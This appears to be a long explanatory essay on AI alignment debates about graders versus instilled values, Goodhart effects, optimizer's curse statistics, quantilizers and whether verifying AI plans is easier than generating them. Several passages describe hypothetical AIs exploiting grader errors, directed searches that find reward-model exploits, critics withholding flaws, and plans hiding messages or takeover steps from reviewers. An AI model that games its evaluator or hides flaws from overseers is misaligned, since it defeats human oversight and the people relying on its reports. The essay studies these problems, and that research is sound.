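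A good grader would also see more than the finished plan. Suppose the plan is to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. A grader who sees only the sequence may have no idea what it is for, even though the AI that chose it has that information. Shah would give the grader all the reasoning that went into the plan, or even the AI's entire training history. This would provide knowledge that Christiano's hypothetical computing power could not supply directly. But it helps only if people can follow the reasoning, and Turner warns that they may not be able to oversee the thoughts behind a plan.

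Shah was also unconvinced by the suggestion that realistic agents are safer because they consider only two or three plans. The plans are presumably not random, so their safety depends on how the agent generated them. They might resemble plans that people have already tried, which would help for a while, but eventually people will want new ones. They might come from a safe subset of all plans, but then somebody has to say what the subset is and why the agent would stay inside it. The agent's values might have produced them, in which case their safety depends on whether those values are right. If the plans weren't strongly selected at all, the AI probably isn't very capable. The safety of Armstrong's list of 25 decisions likewise depended on how the list was generated.

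### Impure diamonds

The dispute then turned to whether an agent also searches for errors in its own values. Turner thinks it doesn't. He sees a value as an influence on decisions in certain situations. In his view, this influence directs the agent's planning, but the agent doesn't treat its strength as a score to raise.

Shah answered with the example of an AI that really does value diamonds and runs fleets of diamond factories. It has an idea that would save energy but introduce some impurities. At its scale, even a 0.001 per cent improvement in efficiency is worth a lot. The AI isn't sure how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond, so it spends time reflecting on the concept. Shah suggested that the AI's search for efficiency was implicitly a search for errors in its concept of a diamond, and that the reflection was a defence against that search. He asked how this differed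 from the problem with graders.

Foster said the difference was in the motive. An AI that wants diamonds treats a doubtful case as a threat to its goal. It might look for other savings that raise no doubts. It might also refuse to accept stones of 99.9 per cent purity until it had found a way to commit itself never to lower the threshold further, in case a series of small concessions left it making something it wouldn't now call a diamond. It may still make a mistake, but it tries not to. An AI that wants high estimates would welcome a mistake in the grader's predictions and build its plan around it.

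Shah replied that an AI of the second kind also protects what it wants. He borrowed a character of Turner's called Bill, who wants only to believe that he has diamonds. A false belief isn't an error from Bill's point of view. But Bill might worry that if he put electrodes in his brain, the person who enjoyed the belief afterwards would no longer be him. In that case, he would study neuroscience first.

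Foster and Shah measure errors against different standards. Neither kind of AI has to seek out errors by its own standard. By its builders' standard, an AI that wants high estimates seeks out errors even if training gave it exactly the goal they intended, while an AI that values diamonds does so only if its concept of a diamond differs from theirs. If the builders would accept one per cent of impurities and the AI's concept allows two, its factories may well make diamonds with two per cent, and the AI will not notice anything wrong however cautious it is.

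The grader design can therefore fail in two ways, because training may give the AI the wrong goal, and the grader may be exploitable even if the AI has the intended goal. The value design can fail only in the first way. Shah accepted this comparison but didn't think it settled the matter, because one large gap can be worse than two small ones. He also thought both problems came from the difficulty of accurately evaluating an AI's plans. Trainers who can't do this will reward pictures of diamonds and instil the wrong values, and trainers who can do it already have a robust grader. Shah called this argument loose and noted a possible flaw. An 80 per cent solution might be good enough for instilling values, while a grader that the AI is trying to beat might need more than 99 per cent.

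If the hole is real, it favours Turner. Foster eventually agreed that values weren't obviously better, though he still found them more promising. Even if people had tools that showed why the AI expected a plan to get a high grade, they would have to keep using them for as long as the AI ran, and the AI would not be aiming for those checks to succeed. Shah said he would go with the grader if he had to choose, mainly because people don't yet know which values they want an AI to have. For example, a grader who can't decide between diamonds and sapphires can give the highest grade to a plan that helps settle the question.

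### How an agent thinks and how it was trained

Turner objects to an AI that thinks about its grades, but not to people grading an AI while they train it. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded action, which can happen without the network coming to want reward. Foster gave the example of an agent that learns to do a backflip from human judgements, without the trainers having to define a backflip. In his view, the agent simply does backflips rather than working out what the judges would like and trying to provide it. This is again a claim about what training produces, and it could be true for backflips but false for an AI that understands its judges.

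Training is a search, and the trainers' judgements are its evaluator, so Turner hasn't got rid of the evaluator, though he has arguably given it an easier task. Suppose an AI chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps, which gives 10²⁰ possible plans. If it picks the plan with the highest grade, a single badly overrated plan anywhere among them can ruin the result. If training consists of ten million attempts, the trainers have to judge only the plans the AI has carried out, which are at most one in ten trillion of the possible plans.

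In another of his essays, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading unnecessary, as well as extremely hard and unnatural. The numbers make it plausible that training needs much less robustness, but the difference is smaller than they imply. The ten million attempts aren't a random sample, because training moves towards whatever earns rewards. If the trainers overrate pictures of diamonds, the AI will produce them more and more often.

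### Closing off parts of the plan space

In 2023 the LessWrong user DragonGod asked why a powerful AI's safety properties should have to withstand adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that someone or something has selected to make a system fail. Chatbots need this protection because some of their users attack them. But DragonGod couldn't see where an attack on a powerful AI's safety properties would come from unless the AI itself was trying to break them, in which case its designers would already have failed.

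One commenter answered that it would come from the AI's own planning. If the AI's values also count as diamonds some objects that are much easier to make, which the commenter called "liemonds", then looking for the plan that scores highest by those values will lead it to liemonds without any malice. The AI might sensibly refuse to simulate a hostile superintelligence, which could manipulate it, and still choose liemonds, because nothing is wrong with them by its own values.

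A critic of this answer thought a sensible planner would never examine its own values for loopholes, because it also chooses what to think about. In training, the AI earned its rewards with real diamonds, so it has learnt to do things like study geology and has never had a reason to look for loopholes. The critic compared this to drawing 10,000 pictures from a program that generates realistic faces and keeping the five that a face detector scores highest. He would bet that all five show faces. A search through every possible arrangement of pixels would be far more likely to find meaningless patterns that the detector scores highly.

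Turner had made the same argument about plans in 2022. He thought it wiser to close off large parts of the plan space than to prepare for everything in it. An agent that understands its own weaknesses wouldn't choose to spend its next hour thinking about someone who is trying to manipulate it. In answer to Dai's worry that an AI that doesn't maximise would lose out to one that does, he also argued that maximising over all plans would waste computation.

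The defender of the liemond argument replied that picking the best of 10,000 pictures is fairly weak selection, equal to about 13 yes-or-no choices. This is safe as long as finding a deceptive picture takes more selection than that, but a powerful planner may apply far more. He also doubted that an intelligent agent would stick to the kinds of plans that training had rewarded. Someone who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can run their minds later. Human evolution did not prepare her for that idea, and the uploaded people would have no genes, but she reaches it by taking her values seriously. An AI inventive enough to be useful might think of liemonds in the same way. He added that anyone who knew which plans to exclude would already be halfway to solving alignment.

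Whether a trained AI would think of liemonds, and want them if it did, is a factual question. The closest evidence anyone offered was about people. Dai observed that people consider few plans and try to avoid bad ideas, yet regularly fall for scams and join cults. Turner pointed out that other people usually design scams and cults to attract believers. Dai thought that many crazy ideologies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts may be more common than he had assumed, but still saw no reason to build an agent that looks for them.

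## The statistics of selecting by an imperfect score

Dai and Turner disagreed partly about how soon lengthening a search causes problems. For a simple search, which draws candidates from a fixed source and keeps the one with the highest score, probability theory gives exact answers. Depending on the distribution of the evaluator's errors, the effects of searching longer range from steady improvement to complete failure.

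### A perfect evaluator

With a perfect evaluator, more search can't make the result worse, because adding candidates never removes the best one already found. Armstrong's first claim therefore holds in this idealised case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, point out that AI research usually assumes better optimisation produces more value for the user. They accept this assumption if the objective includes everything the user wants.

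The gains shrink as the search grows. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten candidates then averages about 1.5, the best of a thousand about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the evaluator makes errors but is unbiased, so that its scores for the same candidate would average out to the true value over many trials. The top-scoring candidate's true value will still be lower than its score on average, because a high score is partly luck. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

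*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, with an unbiased evaluator, the top scorer's average score is at least as high as its average true value. The top scorer's score is at least as high as the truly best candidate's score. Because the evaluator is unbiased, the truly best candidate's score equals its true value on average, and that true value is at least as high as the top scorer's. The top scorer's average score is strictly higher than its average true value whenever luck can change who wins.

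In the simplest example, every option has a true value of zero and the errors are standard normal. The winning score averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten, all of which is disappointment. The effect is smaller when the true values differ. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the top scorer is the best option 73 per cent of the time. The original article gave 0.22 for this case, but *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced that figure because of a simulation error. With gaps of 3 between the options, the disappointment almost disappears.

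Errors that all the candidates share do less harm. A recruiter who scores every candidate ten points too high still ranks them correctly, because only differences between the errors can change which candidate wins.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, stresses that picking the top scorer is usually not a mistake, but believing its score is. The usual remedy is to combine each score with prior knowledge of what such candidates tend to be worth. If every score is equally noisy, this lowers the high scores but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some scores are noisier than others, the winner may change. For example, if true values are standard normal, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 gives an estimated true value of 1.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 4 gives only 0.8.

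Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions for this correction would come from. This is a serious problem when an evaluator has unknown blind spots, because anyone who knew which candidates it overrated could build a better evaluator.

### How more search can make up for noise

Suppose that true values and errors are independent and both standard normal, and that the score is their sum. Because the two have the same distribution, any given score is on average half true value and half error. The top scorer among ten candidates has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. Among a million, the averages are 6.9 and 3.4. On average, the score overstates the top candidate's value by about three times as much in the larger search, but that candidate is much better.

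More generally, if the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the winner's average true value equals the average under a perfect evaluator, divided by √(1 + σ²). The table gives that value for three evaluators.

| Candidates compared | Perfect evaluator | Errors as large as the variation in true value (σ = 1) | Errors three times as large (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
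| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

An evaluator with σ = 3 is very poor, yet with a million candidates it does as well as a perfect evaluator with ten. This is one answer to Christiano's question of why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. Candidates may be easy to generate and better evaluators hard to build, and if the errors are of this kind, extra search makes up for poor evaluation. This is very inefficient, though, since the poor evaluator needs 100,000 times as many candidates.

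The calculation covers a single round of selection. In evolution, the winners of one round supply the candidates for the next, and luck affects which animals reproduce. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models this and finds that moderate selection preserves the fittest genotypes, but very strong selection mostly favors the lucky and becomes counterproductive. So when a search works in rounds, noise alone can make stronger selection harmful.

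### Errors with heavy tails

The table's encouraging results depend on large errors being extremely rare. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5 than from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If large errors instead follow a power law, under which doubling an error makes it only 16 times rarer, while true values stay normal, an ordinary candidate with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times more likely than a good candidate with an error of 5, so the very highest scores indicate large errors.

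In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results. They write the score as V + X, where V is the true value and X the error, and study the average of V among candidates that score at least t, as t grows. This is close to what happens when Armstrong's satisficing inspector keeps raising her standard.

One theorem describes the bad case. The average of V falls back to what it was before any selection if four conditions hold:

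- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which means roughly that when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- Large values of V are much rarer than equally large errors. More exactly, for some power p above 1, tᵖ times the chance that V exceeds t, divided by the chance that X exceeds t, goes to zero.

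The counterpart theorem also requires that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. If V has no upper limit and the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential, as it does for normal errors, the average V of the results that meet the standard grows without bound as the standard rises.

An exponential tail, where each extra point makes an error about 2.7 times rarer, meets the conditions of neither theorem. If the true value V is standard normal and the error X has such a tail, strong selection reweights each true value v in proportion to eᵛ, which shifts the bell curve up by 1. The average true value therefore levels off at 1, however much further the search goes.

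In the bad case, the winner is no better or worse than a candidate drawn at random, so the developer has only wasted the search. This is milder than Armstrong's marketing worlds, where effort put into appearances damages the world itself. Independence rules out such damage because it means that a large error gives no information about how bad the candidate is.

To test whether real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of strings, some random and some written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but the two reward models were small, and tens of thousands of strings provide little evidence about flaws rarer than one in 10,000.

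### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which light tails are then not enough. True values are standard normal, and the evaluator makes no errors at all on candidates worth more than 1 or less than −1. On the ordinary candidates in between, it makes normal errors with a variance of 4. A score of 20 could in principle belong to a candidate that is really worth 20, but such candidates are so rare that it almost certainly belongs to an ordinary one with a large error. However far the search goes, it ends up with something worth at most 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because a candidate near the top of the ordinary range needs a slightly smaller error. Their point stands.)

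This evaluator is unbiased and judges every outstanding candidate perfectly, but its errors on mediocre candidates still limit what the search can achieve. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence of error on quality explains why experiments have found losses from over-optimisation even with reward models whose tails look light.

Research published in 2025 drops the assumption of independence. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises work that sorts cases by comparing the tails of the goal and the error. In the "benign" case, the goal has the heavier tail and further selection keeps helping. As the error's tail gets heavier, selection first becomes useless ("weak" Goodhart) and then harmful ("strong" Goodhart).

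*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the result of selecting by an imperfect score depends on which candidates have the large errors, as well as on how heavy the tails are. In one of its models, the true value has an average of 1 and the largest errors tend to go to the worst candidates. If the probability density of the errors falls with the square of the error, candidates with an error of 100 have an average true value of about 0.02. If it falls with the cube, which gives a lighter tail, their average is only about 0.0002, because errors of 100 are rarer and tend to go to even worse candidates. The model is artificial, and the errors follow a power law in both versions, but it shows that a lighter tail can make the true value fall faster as the error grows.

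### Rare flaws

An evaluator might score almost all candidates accurately but overrate one kind. Suppose a fraction p of candidates are bad but outscore all the others. Each draw avoids them with probability 1 − p, so best-of-n returns a bad candidate with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about np when np is small.

The table below assumes that p is one in a million. It also assumes that the evaluator scores the honest candidates without error, that their true values are standard normal, and that the bad candidates have a true value of 0.

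| Candidates compared | Chance that the winner is bad | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The average peaks at roughly 50,000 candidates and then falls sharply. For the search to be safe, flaws have to be much rarer than 1/n, and how much rarer depends on the damage they do. If a flawed candidate is worth −100 instead of 0, the average is still 3.1 at a thousand candidates, but it falls to 2.8 at ten thousand and to about −5.5 at a hundred thousand.

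A developer who wants at most a 1 per cent risk from a million candidates therefore needs flaws to be rarer than about one in 100 million. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by inspecting random candidates, the developer would have to inspect about 300 million and find no flaws. Running the whole search 300 times and inspecting only the winners would require just 300 inspections. If all 300 winners are good, the risk per search is probably below 1 per cent. But someone has to establish the true value of each winner, and if careful inspection can miss the same flaws as the original score, the test provides no evidence about the risk.

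The formula also assumes that the search draws candidates at random. Suppose that a candidate has 20 features, each present or absent with equal probability, and that the flaw occurs only when all 20 are present. About one candidate in a million has all 20, so random sampling typically takes hundreds of thousands of draws to find the flaw. But if each feature raises the score a little, a search can start from any candidate, change one feature at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. It then reaches the flaw after comparing at most 21 candidates, which is few enough to count as safe under the 1/n rule.

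The shortcut works only because the score rises on the way to the flaw. If the first 19 features made no difference to the score, changing one at a time would give no guidance. An AI that understood the evaluator wouldn't need it and could work out directly which 20 features to combine. Turner worries about this kind of search, and no estimate of p from random samples protects against it.

Kwa and colleagues ran a directed search of this kind on one of their reward models, adjusting strings of text piece by piece to raise the score. The search took a few hours on one processor, and the best string it found scored 2.2, compared with an average of about 0.3 for the chat model's own output. The chat model would produce that string about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts, so a search by sampling would never have found it.

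### How far a search moves from its source

The number of candidates is thus a poor measure of search pressure once the search stops sampling blindly. Researchers often instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares what a search returns with what its source would have produced. For each result, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the search is to return that result than the source is to produce it, then averages these logarithms over the search's results. If the search leaves the probabilities unchanged, the divergence is zero.

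For best-of-n the calculation is short. Let u be the fraction of the source's output that a candidate outscores. For a random candidate, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of this among winners is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, this is 1.4 for ten candidates, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million. Each tenfold increase in candidates eventually adds only about 2.3. (In 2023, the comparison of 10,000 pictures to 13 yes-or-no choices used just the first term, with logarithms to base 2.)

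*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a source produces a good and a bad answer equally often, the best of a large number of draws is almost always the good one. Selection can at most double the good answer's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws, which is typical of long texts.

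On this scale, a search that always returned the string Kwa and colleagues found would have a divergence of about 1,340, over a hundred times that of best-of-n with a million candidates. This suggests controlling a search by limiting its divergence rather than its number of candidates. Developers who train a model against a reward model commonly subtract a penalty from the score in proportion to the divergence from the original model, so that training favours high scores only if they don't require strange outputs.

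Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model scores above t with probability 1/t³, so it scores above 10,000 once in 10¹² outputs. If a modified model scores that high once in a thousand outputs, its average score rises by at least 10 points. Its divergence is only about 0.02, a tenth of what best-of-two can reach. The other 999 outputs are the same as before, so the true value has hardly improved. With normally distributed scores, the same change would require a divergence of around 50,000.

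This theorem doesn't require independence. It shows that such a model exists, not that training would find it, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow during training. They note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. But capping the reward creates another problem when real stakes are heavy-tailed, because an AI that trades shares, for example, would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

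### What the score leaves out

A score can also mislead without any random error if it measures only some of the things people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with several attributes that a person values, such as the revenue and the diversity of a video feed. Improving any attribute uses up a limited resource. To raise a score that covers only some of the attributes, a robot will take resources from the others.

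Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is their sum, and the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the score, since these are the easiest to measure. If the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, the total is 16. As the robot raises the first two, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. After that, the gains in revenue and engagement are smaller than the losses in diversity and well-being, so the total falls. When diversity and well-being reach zero, the score is at its highest and the total is 14.1, less than at the start.

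The damage stops there because this version of the example doesn't let any attribute fall below zero. The main theorem covers cases without that floor. It assumes that the person always prefers more of each attribute and that increasing any attribute uses more of the resource. Optimizing an incomplete score to its limit then eventually pushes the total value below any given level, if two further conditions hold. Moving the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The harm comes from competition for resources, as with Armstrong's fields of apples and bananas.

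Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The robot could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that every gain in the score is a real gain, but nobody knows how to specify this for a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Or the person could keep revising the score to cover what she currently cares about most. In the feed example, revenue and engagement are the right things to measure at the start because they are scarce. When all four attributes reach 5, the person should switch the robot off, since the limit allows no total above 20. Until such a point, revising the score guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. So the search must also be slower than the evaluator. An evaluator that is adequate for a slow search may fail with a faster one that changes the world in the same direction.

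### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits search pressure directly (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

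This turns Armstrong's satisficing into a rule with a guarantee. A quantilizer drops the actions outside the top fraction q and multiplies the probability of the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm times its probability, so if harm is never negative, expected harm can't grow by more than a factor of 1/q. The harm can be anything the score leaves out, and nobody has to be able to describe it. If one human action in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a disastrous one, even if all the disasters have top scores.

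Best-of-n with a hundred candidates carries nearly the same risk, so the quantilizer is clearly safer only when the search is larger. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can rank a billion actions and choose at random from the best ten million. About a thousand of those ten million are disastrous, so its risk is still one in 10,000, whereas the top scorer among the billion is almost certain to be a disaster. The quantilizer also scores slightly higher than best-of-100 at nearly the same risk. If scores are normally distributed, its choice averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of a hundred. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better.

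The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one base action in a hundred is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose a disastrous action every time. Disastrous actions could be that common if a hostile AI supplied the actions, or if many ordinary-looking plans had terrible side effects. MIRI describes a related problem that arises when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value. People may accept such actions because the benefits and harms balance out, but a quantilizer could multiply the harms by 1/q without increasing the benefits to match.

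Repeated choices can also weaken the bound if the harm depends on a combination of actions. With q = 0.1, two choices can make the harmful combination 100 times as likely, and 20 choices can make it 10²⁰ times as likely. For example, an AI might buy or sell one share every minute while a computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the result as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but the sequence could be any program. A quantilizer that chose whole sequences at once would keep the original bound, but it would need a base distribution over sequences.

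The bound applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If people would think of a certain brilliant design once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten million. For the quantilizer to produce it reliably, q would have to be about one in a billion, and the expected cost could then be a billion times that of the base distribution.

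## Complexity theory on checking and finding

A quantilizer limits the search because its designers don't trust the score. Some tasks don't need this limit, because a check that takes little computation catches every bad candidate, however extensive the search. Complexity theorists study which tasks are like this by comparing the computation needed to find an answer with the computation needed to check one.

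### P, NP and certificates

Suppose someone has a list of 40 whole numbers and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly one million. Each number is either in or out, so there are 2⁴⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million subsets a second, trying them all would take nearly 13 days. But checking one proposed subset takes at most 39 additions. The proposed subset is a certificate, meaning evidence that makes a "yes" quick to check.

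A programmer can do better than trying every combination by splitting the list into two halves of 20, computing the roughly one million sums that each half allows, and looking for a pair, one from each half, that adds up to the target. But this work doubles with every two numbers added to the list, while the check grows by at most two additions. With 200 numbers, each half allows about 10³⁰ sums, and the check takes at most 199 additions.

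P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the question itself. Most researchers believe that some questions in NP are outside P, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, the subset question is one of those outside P. A proof would concern the hardest cases as questions get longer, so it wouldn't show how hard a particular business plan is to check.

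### Writing a program that halts

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people read too much into the gap between checking and finding in NP. Problems in NP have, by definition, solutions that are easy to check, so it is hardly surprising that checking them is easier than finding them.

His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If some program H could do this, another program could run H on its own code and then do the opposite, running forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about that program either way.

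One commenter objected that the example compares two different tasks. The writer of a program can pick an easy one, while the checker has to handle any program it is given. If both have to answer the same yes-or-no question, checking can't be harder than finding, because the checker can repeat the finder's work.

Christiano replied that a person who delegates work can insist on results that are easy to check. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. If he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he receives does, he can send it back.

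Another commenter would ask for a proof along with the program and send back any proof that was too hard to follow. Asking for a proof also resolves a different example from the thread. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who multiplied them supplies the factors, the check is quick.

Web developers already work like this. Most sites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because harmful HTML is hard to tell from harmless HTML. They accept only a simpler format, which rules out some attractive layouts. A developer who rejects every AI plan that people can't follow may lose much more, since the best plan might be one of them.

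Formal proofs are the extreme case of an easy check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that "a proof checker cannot be flattered", but also that no one has solved the problem of translating an empirical claim, such as that a drug target is promising, into a statement the checker could handle. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases are complex enough, though this doesn't rule out certificates made for individual cases. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly treats computational limits as an obstacle to a general certifying procedure, but leaves open that some restricted systems can be checked.

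### Adversaries and unnoticed flaws

Sending back doubtful work helps only if bad work looks doubtful. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for cases that fool both the verifier and the person who relies on it. He thinks verification is hard because the verifier has to be right for all inputs.

Christiano had argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth thought this sample was biased because people mostly outsource tasks whose results they can check. He added that reviewing is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work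 to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

That is a good answer when the client can tolerate some losses. If an auditor has a 30 per cent chance of catching each padded bill, a contractor who pads five bills has an 83 per cent chance of getting caught. But the answer is inadequate if a single undetected plan could disable the auditor.

They agreed that it is harder to verify that an arbitrary program is secure than to write a secure one. Christiano said this was because an attacker can hide a weakness in one place, while the defender has to look everywhere. But he argued that once somebody correctly claims that a particular line contains a weakness, the claim is usually easy to check, and that AI systems could search for such weaknesses. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that people still struggle to confirm once it has been pointed out.

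Wentworth thought that people would usually miss such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any was very weak evidence. He also cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that a lawyer can expose a real flaw without convincing ordinary people. Another commenter doubted this, because juries might err for other reasons, such as courts explaining the rules badly or jurors ignoring them.

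Christiano answered that flaws vary in how hard they are to confirm. If some are practically impossible to confirm, others should take ten hours or a hundred, and people could look for those. In software, a person who can't convince anyone of a weakness can also demonstrate it by breaking in. He had looked at results from a contest to write malicious code that looks innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

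Christiano's argument is stronger than Wentworth's for software, because running the attack shows whether it works. The only comparable test of a plan to reorganise an economy is to carry it out, so Wentworth's worry about flaws that nobody would recognise is much harder to dismiss there.

### "A flaw exists" and "no flaw exists"

One example is enough to show that a plan has a flaw, but showing that the plan is safe requires establishing that it has no serious flaw. The subset question has the same asymmetry. A friend who says that some subset adds up to one million can produce it, but a friend who says that none does has nothing similar to produce. Questions where every "no" has a quickly checkable certificate form the class coNP. Researchers conjecture that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that some true claims of "none exists" have no short proof.

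A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* wrote that the question of whether a plan is free of hidden messages capable of ending the world is "more co-NPish than NP-ish". Even if the plan contains no such message, seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to rule one out. He suspected it would be harder still to tell whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world.

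Someone else asked Christiano how AI critics would help with this. If people fix each problem an AI names and then have it look again, they never have good reason to trust a verdict that everything is fine. When the critic reports no more flaws, there may be none left, or there may be some that it can't find or withholds. Even an honest critic that finds each flaw 90 per cent of the time has only a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten flaws in a plan, if its misses are independent. A report of no flaws is good evidence only if the critic is at least as good at finding flaws as the planner is at hiding them.

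Sometimes, though, the absence of a flaw is easy to prove. If all 40 numbers are even and the target is odd, no subset can add up to it, and nobody has to try any of them. Engineers can choose designs that allow the same kind of argument. For example, a robot arm bolted to the floor can't leave the factory whatever its software does. But a design chosen for its simple safety argument may still cause harm in ways the argument doesn't cover.

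### "Easier" and "easy"

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Christiano finds verification generally "easy" in some sense, which is a stronger claim than that verification is easier than generation. A commenter who shared many of Christiano's views objected that these are completely different claims and that he needed only the weaker one. He said he didn't much care whether his refrigerator or keyboard had flaws he had failed to notice, unless making a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

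Wentworth argued that people can outsource the properties they can easily check, but that these don't include everything they care about. As an example, he described sitting at a desk until his neck hurt. The screen was at an awkward angle, but he had adjusted to it without noticing and had to examine the setup to find the cause.

The two claims matter for different decisions. If a report takes 1,000 hours to write and 100 hours to check, checking is ten times easier, so it makes sense to delegate the writing. But a manager with only ten hours can't check it. Someone who builds her own keyboard will also overlook flaws, as the commenter's argument implies, but nobody is hiding them from her. When someone else builds it and may be hiding flaws, she needs to know how much her check would miss, and she can't learn that by comparing how hard it is to check a keyboard and to build one.

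Another participant pointed out that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense. If someone could write a short program that scored any refrigerator by the buyer's long-term values, the task would be in P, since the buyer could score every model in the shop and take the best. Nobody can write that program, and a faster computer wouldn't help. Writing down the standard is a generation task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes, for AI models, between judging, which applies a specification to a given object, and writing the specification, which means producing it from scratch. So building a verifier may be no easier than generating a solution, even if using the verifier is easier.

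### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

A judge who can't check an answer may still be able to settle an argument about it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about a question by taking turns making short statements to a human judge, who then picks a winner. Each system tries only to win.

In the example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the fast passport service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, but if both debaters play well, the line of argument they follow is the one that decides the question.

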